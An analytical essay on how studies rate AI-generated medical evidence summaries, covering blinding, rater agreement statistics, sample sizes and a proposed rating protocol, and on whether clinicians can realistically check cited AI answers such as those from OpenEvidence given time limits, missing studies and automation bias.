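In a typical study, clinicians read summaries from several sources and rate each one, most often on a five-point scale. The researchers hide who or what wrote each summary (blinding), because clinicians may rate a summary differently if they know a machine wrote it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) covers 142 evaluations, of which only 41 reported blinding, 20 did not use it, and 80 gave no information.

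Random order matters too, since a mediocre summary looks better after a terrible one. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) coded the answers as AI1 to AI5 and reshuffled the codes for every question. *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling* (2026), which compares two models' advice on heart bypass surgery, put every answer in the same font and removed emojis that might identify a model. But it gave the four surgeons the two models' answers in separate booklets, five days apart. Strong first answers could then raise the marks for a whole booklet, and any change in how the surgeons marked between sessions would look like a difference between the models.

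Blinding can also fail. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, ten specialists each summarised the literature on one question, and Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did so for the same questions. The specialists then marked the summaries on topics other than their own. They gave the human summaries the highest marks for correctness, completeness, conciseness and clinical usefulness, although the lead over Sonnet was not statistically significant. They also correctly identified the human summary among the four in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with about 25% expected by chance. Some of their preference for human summaries may therefore be a preference for a colleague's familiar style.

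Scores on a scale depend on how strict the rater is. Researchers can avoid this by asking raters to pick the better of two summaries or to rank several, as the hypospadias team did, because a strict doctor and a lenient one can still agree on the order. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best summary is good enough to use, and people who compare two texts tend to reward style. In the MSLR study, raters' preferences followed fluency and were almost unrelated to whether the direction of effect was right.

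### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who mark carelessly will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. To calculate *p*ₑ, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each answer and adds up the products.

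For MS², DeYoung and colleagues had two annotators label the same 50 reviews. The annotators agreed on 86%, and kappa was 0.76. Chance agreement must have been about 42%, since (0.86 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.76.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rated labels that language models had given to health questions. They gave the same rating 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. The average rating was above 4.8 out of 5, so the ratings varied little. If two raters each approve 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Researchers should report both percentage agreement and kappa.

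On a five-point scale, unweighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Linearly weighted kappa penalizes disagreements in proportion to the size of the gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average gap between the raters' scores to the average gap expected by chance.

### One doctor's marks and another's

Wallace and colleagues used this weighted version and describe their rating process in unusual detail. Iain Marshall, a doctor and one of the researchers, first marked a pilot set of 50 summaries, five for each of ten reviews. The team then hired three people with medical training through the freelancing site Upwork and had them mark the same set.

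Two of the three candidate raters gave high marks to everything, including summaries that plainly contradicted the reviewers' conclusions. Only the third was reliable, with a kappa of 0.535 against Marshall on factuality. Medical training was clearly not enough to make a rater reliable, and a team that had hired one rater without a pilot could easily have ended up with useless data. The 0.535 probably overstates the third rater's agreement with Marshall, because the team chose the best of three candidates on the same 50 summaries that produced the figure.

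The hired doctor then rated 500 summaries for about $1,500. The summaries were shown in a new random order for each review, without naming the systems that wrote them. The doctor first saw only the summary and rated its relevance and coherence. The next page added the reviewers' conclusion, and the doctor recorded the direction of the reviewers' finding and rated how far the summary agreed with their key conclusions, which the researchers call factuality.

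As a second check, Marshall marked the summaries for ten more reviews. The two doctors gave the same mark 80% of the time for relevance and 68% for fluency. Kappa fell to 0.04 only for factuality, where Marshall's marks averaged 1.62 points higher.

A kappa near zero can come from a difference in strictness as well as from unrelated marks. Suppose one doctor gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 points, and another gives the same summaries 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order. The average gap between their marks is 2 points, and it stays 2 points when the marks are shuffled, because every mark from the lenient doctor is at least as high as every mark from the strict one. Kappa is therefore 0.

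Something like this probably happened here, at least in part. The comparison between systems still holds, because the two doctors ranked the five systems in much the same order. On the 20 reviews that Marshall marked, tagged input raised the average from 3.35 to 3.70, a smaller gain than the hired doctor found but in the same direction.

The absolute figures are less reliable. The best system's 54 factual summaries out of 100 are those that the hired doctor scored above 3. A rater who scored 1.6 points higher would give many of the 2s and 3s a score above 3, and the same system would look much better.

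Marshall reread the cases where the doctors' scores differed by two points or more and judged most of the differences reasonable. The most common cause was a reference conclusion with two messages. In an invented example, the reference conclusion is "There is no reliable evidence that the drug prevents falls, although two small trials suggest a benefit", and the generated summary is "There is insufficient evidence that the drug prevents falls." One doctor could reasonably give this summary a 5 and another a 2, because they had to cover both messages with one score and had no instructions on how to weigh them.

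### Direction and strength

The MS² annotators had the easier task of sorting the main claim of each text into one of five classes, such as "positive effect" or "insufficient evidence", rather than rating how well two texts matched.

The kappa of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 0.04, since one study used classes and the other a weighted scale. It also has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.9, because it comes from only 50 reviews. With classes, an annotator has to label the falls conclusion either "positive" or "insufficient", and two people who follow the same habit will agree even though neither label is adequate. Still, the MSLR annotators showed the same split within one study, agreeing well on direction but poorly on how strong the reviewers' claims were.

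Physicians show a similar pattern on other tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed less on how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles any number of raters.

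Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. Which physician made the judgement explained only 2.4% of the variation. Differences in strictness between physicians seem to matter far less when the question is narrow, which is a good reason to replace one broad mark with several narrow ones.

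Even with narrow questions, the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mainly on borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation, but it is one of the few causes a study team can address.

Raters may therefore be able to judge strength of evidence if they have a fixed scale, which GRADE provides, and the information needed to use it. They should take the certainty of the reference summary from the reviewers' rating for that outcome, because the wording of the summary is unreliable. In the 2022 cystic fibrosis review, the results section uses "may" and the conclusion uses "probably" for the same evidence.

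### Clinicians answering the questions themselves

Experts can also do the same task as the models, providing a human baseline. For MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues recruited three outside clinicians from different specialties, with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 20 randomly chosen questions using the same material as the models, so they saw only an abstract wherever the models did. They took about ten minutes per question.

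Two clinicians got 15 of 20 right and one got 13, an average of 72%. The paper uses the best score as the human baseline, which no model reached. Its main text describes that score as below 75%, though 15 out of 20 is exactly 75%.

The gap between the clinicians and the models is less certain than it appears. The 95% interval for the clinicians' 15 out of 20 is 53% to 89%, which includes the 62.4% scored by the best model, DeepSeek V3. The models also answered the full set of questions, while the clinicians answered only 20, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

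The baseline is more informative about the raters than about the models. These clinicians disagreed with Cochrane's reviewers on at least a quarter of the questions and agreed moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.43, in a version for more than two raters). A doctor who has ten minutes with the abstracts can't reliably tell whether a summary of them is right, so raters need the reviewers' conclusion and data.

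### How much a hundred summaries can show

When a share *p* of *n* summaries is good, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 54 out of 100 summaries are good, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of summaries grows.

| Summaries rated | Margin around 54% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
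| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Wallace and colleagues' tagged version produced factual summaries for 54 of 100 reviews, and the version with sorted input did so for 46 of the same reviews. If the two had summarised different reviews, the margin of error on that 8-point gap would be about 14 points either way. Because they summarised the same ones, a paired analysis, which compares the two summaries of each review, can be more precise. Neither margin accounts for differences in strictness between doctors, and having the same doctor rate more summaries would not reduce that uncertainty.

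### Clinical tools and the wider literature

In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing AI systems. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the team tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The tests used medical exam questions, open-ended health conversations, and real questions from physicians. Twelve blinded clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' questions.

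The general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three rounds. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In the health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its experts rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, completeness and verifiability. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a change of models can't fully explain the difference. The choice of questions and raters probably matters a great deal. One of the analyses covers only OpenEvidence users, who may recognise its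 style even without being told its name.

None of the three rounds in *Nature Medicine* tested synthesis of conflicting studies. Some of the physicians' questions may have involved trials that disagree, but an overall score would not show how the systems handled the disagreement.

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged models' answers. They sorted the studies into five uses, none of which is evidence synthesis: answering medical questions, supporting clinical decisions, educating patients, educating medical students and staff, and helping with clinical records.

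The review groups raters' criteria under accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Consistency means that an answer doesn't contradict itself or change when someone repeats the question, so it doesn't cover how a summary handles conflicting trials. Only 10 of the 71 studies looked at whether credible sources supported the answers, and 12 looked at possible harm.

The methods were also loose. In 22 studies the panel had only one or two raters, and at least 23 used the researchers' own scoring criteria. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. Study authors mentioned the subjectivity of their raters more often than any other limitation.

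### A rating protocol

A better protocol for evidence summaries would split the single factuality mark into four judgements, each with its own materials.

| Judgement | What the rater has | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | One text at a time, either the summary or the reference | What does the treatment do to this outcome, according to the text? | Raises it, lowers it, little or no difference, not stated |
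| Strength | One text at a time; for the reference, the reviewers' GRADE rating | How certain is that result? | High, moderate, low, very low, not stated |
| Omission | The summary and a list of the review's main outcomes, harms and caveats, fixed beforehand | Is each item in the summary? | Yes or no for each item |
| Support | One sentence and the table of trial results, with source passages | Do the results support the sentence? | Fully, partly, not at all, contradicted |

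Raters label the summary and the reference separately, and a program compares the labels. In the falls example, the reference is labelled "lowers it", with low or very low certainty depending on the reviewers' rating. The summary is labelled "not stated" for direction and probably "very low" for strength. Researchers can then report that the summary conveyed the weakness of the evidence but left out the possible benefit, without asking a doctor to decide how many points to deduct.

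The rest of the procedure follows from what went wrong elsewhere:

1. Plant errors in a pilot set, such as a reversed result, a dropped "may" and a missing side effect, and keep only the raters who catch them.
2. Mix the reviewers' own conclusions in with the generated summaries, strip the formatting, and shuffle the order for each review.
3. Have two people make every judgement separately, and a third settle the differences.
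4. Publish raw agreement and kappa for each of the four judgements, calculated before anyone settles the differences.
5. Rate about 400 reviews if the aim is a margin of 5 points, and fix the analysis in advance.

At the $3 per summary that Wallace and colleagues paid, having two raters judge 400 summaries would cost $2,400 per system. The actual cost would be higher, because raters would make four judgements per summary instead of giving one mark, and would have to read a table to check support.

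*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), the closest existing scheme, tests agents that search the literature by comparing their answers with recent Cochrane reviews. Its criteria cover the conclusion, the certainty and the harms, and it penalises fabricated citations and overclaiming. Blinded physicians will grade the answers after the developer freezes them, but have not yet done so. In a first evaluation without the physicians, open-weight agents reported the latest review well when they had found and read it, but even then they tended to overstate its conclusions. A rater who judged only the direction of the conclusions would have marked those answers correct.

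## Whether clinicians can check a summary in use

The raters in these studies had set aside time to evaluate the summaries. A doctor who reads a generated summary between patients has minutes to decide whether to act on it, and usually has no reviewers' conclusion to compare it with. The citations are meant to make up for this by letting the doctor check the summary against its sources.

### What clinicians ask

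The best data on use come from OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes answers with citations. It was one of the two clinical products in the *Nature Medicine* comparison. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of its users in *JAMA*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covers 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

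Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis. Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers know least about the tool's accuracy on treatment, where doctors use it most. Treatment questions are also the kind that evidence summaries answer.

Between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Some of this probably reflects how the researchers defined a field, since emergency doctors routinely treat heart attacks and broken bones. Even 35% is a lot, because doctors are least likely to notice a wrong answer about an unfamiliar disease.

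Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA Network, the journal's publisher, licenses content to the platform. These ties matter less than they would if the study had tested accuracy, but it only counted users. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains that the team used a language model to classify the questions, so the shares of each question type are less certain than the counts.

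### The time a full check takes

To check a summary fully, a doctor has to:

1. open each cited study;
2. confirm that it found what the summary attributes to it;
3. check that its patients, doses and comparator fit the patient in question;
4. judge how well the researchers ran it;
5. look for relevant studies that the summary left out.

Eight citations is realistic. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied the AI answers that Google shows above its search results for medical questions, and the answers with citations had 8.5 on average. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), it takes about two to five minutes to find a paper from its author and year, distinguish it from similar papers, and check that it supports the claim. The other times in this table are assumptions based on a fairly fast doctor.

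| Step | Minutes per study | Minutes for eight studies |
|---|---|---|
| Find the study and confirm the finding | 2–5 | 16–40 |
| Check that it fits the patient | 1–2 | 8–16 |
| Judge its quality | 3–10 | 24–80 |
| Search once for missing studies | – | 10–30 |
| Total | | 58–166 |

A full check would therefore take between one and nearly three hours. Direct links save the time spent searching. An abstract of 245 words, the average in the Cochrane collection, takes about a minute to read, so a doctor with working links could confirm eight findings in eight minutes if the abstracts contained everything needed. Abstracts often leave out necessary details, however. In the test on cancer trials by Windisch and colleagues, for example, some abstracts did not mention groups of patients who were eligible according to the full papers.

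Primary care appointments last about 20 minutes in the United States and 10 in Britain, and the doctor has to spend most of that time with the patient. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians spent about nine minutes on each written case (519 seconds with a language model and 565 without). Confirming eight findings cited by author name and year would take at least 16 minutes.

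Clinicians have 0.4 to 0.8 questions per patient, according to a systematic review that *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* cites. A doctor who sees 20 patients in a day would have 8 to 16 questions, and confirming the cited findings for all of them would take two to eleven hours.

OpenEvidence cites far more than eight sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, counted 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts, or about 33 per answer. They found no fabricated citations but did not test whether the sources support the claims. At two to five minutes per citation, a doctor would need 66 to 166 minutes to check this for one answer.

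### Studies the summary leaves out

A doctor who opened every citation would still learn only about the studies in the summary. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, measured how many studies are missing. They took the questions of 20 Cochrane reviews, which included 442 studies in all, and asked three chatbots to find primary studies for each question. The reviews were published in mid-2026, after the training data of all three chatbots ended. They asked each question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, so each chatbot gave 12 responses per question.

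| Chatbot | Share of a review's studies cited in one response, on average | Share of all 442 studies cited in at least one response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| All three | 39.2% | 74.2% |

Asking again or asking another chatbot turns up more studies, but 114 of the 442 studies did not appear in any of the 720 responses. Questions from a "researcher" recovered slightly more studies than questions from a "clinician" (42.8% against 38.6%).

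The test put the chatbots at a disadvantage in some ways. Liu and colleagues did not ask them for every study and barred them from using systematic reviews, which would have been the quickest way to find the rest. They also used the ordinary chat mode instead of the slower modes designed for long literature searches, though a doctor with a quick question would probably use the ordinary mode too.

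The studies that the chatbots missed were smaller, with a median of 97 patients against 195 for the studies they found. Small trials get little weight in a pooled estimate, so leaving them out often does no harm, but it can change the conclusion. The three trials of chest compressions by bystanders give a pooled risk ratio of 1.22 (interval 1.01 to 1.46). Without the Seattle trial, the smallest of the three, the risk ratio is 1.18 (0.97 to 1.45), and the benefit is no longer statistically significant. A doctor who checked a summary of the other two trials against their papers would find every number correct, so the check would not reveal the missing trial.

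A smaller experiment also found that a summary's citations can be correct while its selection of trials is incomplete. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models, without web search, for the three key trials of a class of immunotherapy drugs in lung cancer. They repeated the question five times. The evaluators could trace every source, and 105 of the 107 facts they checked were right. But only one trial, KEYNOTE-024, was among those named most often by all three models. These drugs have more than three important trials, so different lists can all be defensible, but a reader who saw only one list would not know that the model could have chosen other trials.

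The quickest way to find studies missing from a summary is to compare its citations with those in a recent systematic review. Many questions have no such review, and doctors may be most inclined to ask a chatbot about those questions.

### How often people open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine chatbots. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, without mentioning references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, clicking on about 12% of them and moving the cursor over about 22%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from chatbots with poor references.

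Twelve students asked why leaves change colour are a weak guide to how doctors would perform, since doctors know more and have more at stake. The models also date from July 2025. Still, the students' only task was to judge accuracy, and a doctor in clinic has much less time.

The available evidence on doctors is what they told a reporter. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relates that NBC News asked users of OpenEvidence how often they open its sources, and most said they do so only after an unexpected result. Checking only surprising answers is a sensible way to save time, and it works for errors that contradict what the doctor already believes. It fails when a wrong answer confirms a mistaken belief, or when the doctor has no expectation, as may happen outside their own field. It also can't reveal a missing study, because nothing in the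 answer looks odd.

OpenEvidence could measure this much better than interviews can, because it could record which links users open. Researchers could then compare the links opened for questions inside and outside the user's specialty. Nonalgorithmic also calls for measuring how often clinicians check an answer, and whether they keep checking as they come to trust the tool.

### Accepting wrong advice

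Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

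| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A useful tool would also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, though rarer errors might be even harder to catch. I worry more about the effort of checking summaries than of checking suggestions about mammograms. The radiologists had all the evidence in front of them and could check a suggestion by looking at the image, while the reader of a summary has to find the papers.

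In a simulation with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also pushed diagnostic accuracy below what the participants achieved without help. The same article cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often. Both findings are a concern for summaries, because many questions fall outside the asker's field. Recent graduates also use OpenEvidence the most relative to their numbers. The closest experiment to reading a generated summary is a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

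Doctors do not always defer, however. In the 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If the doctors with the model had copied its answers, they would have scored much higher, so they must have rejected or overlooked some good advice.

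*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist visit. To test whether doctors copied the chatbot's text, the researchers trained a classifier to tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The classifier did hardly better than chance, and the two groups of doctors did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, and the trial did not test what happens when its advice is wrong.

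Clinicians also need some knowledge of their own to check a summary. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-scanning study in which 36 young adults looked at pictures and learned that they would have to remember them, could forget them, or would get a reminder later. When they expected a reminder, a computer model classified their brain activity as forgetting 76% of the time. This is only a hint that doctors who rely on a tool may lose the knowledge they need to judge it, because remembering pictures for a few moments is very different from years of medical training.

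### Errors found in OpenEvidence

A study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows the kind of error a doctor would have to catch. Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches pharmacy there, and four colleagues reviewed existing research on OpenEvidence and then asked the tool specific questions about drug treatment. In June 2026, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, praised their paper for examining how the tool summarises its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

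UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose, and that when asked about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question.

These chosen examples show which checks would have worked, but measuring how often such errors happen would require a large random sample of real questions. A doctor or pharmacist can catch a wrong dose in a minute by looking it up in a standard drug reference, without opening any of the cited papers. Bergsbaken therefore recommends using AI tools alongside other resources. The miscarriage error is harder to catch because the cited research can be genuine and accurately summarized. The doctor has to notice that the patients or the treatment differ from those in the question,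 and a quoted sentence may not mention either.

Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on verifiability in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. A news article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), apparently about the same study, reports that OpenEvidence supplied the more than 600 questions. A verifiability rating also reflects how easy an answer looks to check, and a doctor who rates an answer highly may still miss a planted error.

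### Who is responsible for the check

For *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (2023), Yun, Marshall and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in systematic reviewing from several countries. The experts thought language models could help draft summaries, make templates, condense information and cross-check human work. They feared text that was confident but wrong, a loss of accountability and large numbers of poor reviews.

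The models of that time were much weaker, but cross-checking is still a good idea. If a reviewer reaches a conclusion first and then asks a model to look for mistakes, the model's answer can't anchor the reviewer's judgement. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence a question sees the model's answer before reaching a conclusion, so the answer can anchor the doctor's judgement.

The current guidance for reviewers is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Four organisations that publish or support reviews back it in a 2025 joint position statement: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a research institute) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They must be able to show that AI did not compromise the rigour of their methods, and they must report any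 use in which it made or suggested judgements.

These rules work for a review because named authors spend months on it and readers can hold them to account. Doctors rarely open the trials behind a Cochrane review either, but they don't need to because other people already have. When software writes a summary on demand, no human author has checked it before the doctor reads it. Qi and Pan argue that a language model cannot take responsibility for its reasoning, so the responsibility falls on the doctor, who has the least time for it. Jeannot advises doctors to check every answer that guides a treatment against the cited sources. By the estimate above, few could do this for every question.

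### Aids to checking

Developers have built several features that shorten the check.

| Aid | Step it shortens | What it leaves to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the source | Finding the study | Reading it |
| Quoted passage | Confirming the finding | Whether the quotation covers the whole claim, and whether the study fits the patient |
| Study table | Comparing patients, doses and results | Whether the numbers are right |
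| Evidence grade | Judging quality | Whether the grade is right |
| List of studies found but not used | Spotting wrongly excluded studies | Studies that the search never found |

If a summary comes with quoted passages, a study table and a grade, a doctor might check eight statements in about four minutes and read the table and grade in another three, which would fit into some consultations. This estimate assumes that the quotations are complete, but the tests of quoted passages showed that they often are not.

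Evidence grades are the newest of these aids. OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade in July 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, it adapts GRADE and shows the strength of the cited literature next to the answer within moments. The company wants it to cover the many everyday questions that no formal review has appraised. Samuel Finlayson, its vice president for medical AI, who also co-wrote the *JAMA* study, argues that expert teams do invaluable work but can't cover every question.

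This is a reasonable goal, and even a rough grade could stop a doctor from treating a small observational study like a large trial. But GRADE rates a whole body of evidence for one outcome. Two of its five reasons for lowering a rating, inconsistency and imprecision, depend on which studies are in the set, and a third, publication bias, concerns studies that may be missing from it. A search that misses the Seattle trial makes the evidence on chest compressions look less precise than it is, and one that misses a trial that found no benefit makes the evidence look too consistent.

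Automated grading of evidence has also been unreliable in published tests, including MetaRigor's. EvidenceGrade may do better, and comparing its grades with recent Cochrane ratings would show whether it does. But doctors would rely on its grades most when no review exists, and then there are no ratings to compare them with.

### Whether the aids are enough

The main argument for the aids is that the alternative is often worse. About two-thirds of clinicians' questions go unanswered, according to the review cited in *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform*. A doctor who reads a summary with sources and checks one of them is probably better informed than one who looks nothing up. This comparison assumes that a doctor without the tool would rely on memory, but sometimes the doctor would have asked a colleague or referred the patient.

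Doctors don't need to check every statement in a summary, because usually only one or two decide the treatment, and confirming those takes a few minutes. Checking statements at random would be much less useful. If one of eight statements is wrong, a doctor who checks two at random has only a 25% chance of finding it.

Many users could share the work of checking an answer. If ten doctors receive the same answer and each checks one statement in eight at random, the chance that at least one of them finds a given error is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. With 20 doctors it is 93%. This would require everyone to receive the same answer, the doctors to report what they find, and someone to correct the text. Published reviews can meet these conditions more easily than answers newly written for each question.

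The argument against the aids is that they may increase doctors' trust without making them check. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's experiment were satisfied with answers whose sources they hadn't opened. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations of a machine's reasoning don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* presents trust as a benefit. It describes an assistant that opens its sources in a window inside the patient's record, and says this design allows rapid verification and "reinforces trust in the AI's recommendations". More trust is a benefit only if the recommendations are reliable. According to Jeannot's summary, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warns that a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has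 interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

The aids are probably good enough for catching wrong statements when a doctor uses them, but how often doctors do so is an open question. They are not good enough for catching missing studies, because a doctor can't inspect a source that the tool never showed. The developer can find those much more easily, for example by regularly comparing the tool's citations with the study lists of new Cochrane reviews, as Liu and colleagues did, and publishing the share it missed.

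An experiment could test whether doctors catch errors in summaries. They would read summaries for realistic cases, both in and outside their own specialty, under normal time pressure. Some summaries would contain a planted error, such as a reversed result, a trial in the wrong patients or a missing large trial. One group would get plain text, another would get text with citations, and a third would also get quotations, tables and evidence grades. If the third group was more confident but caught no more errors, the added material would be reassuring doctors without helping them check the summary.
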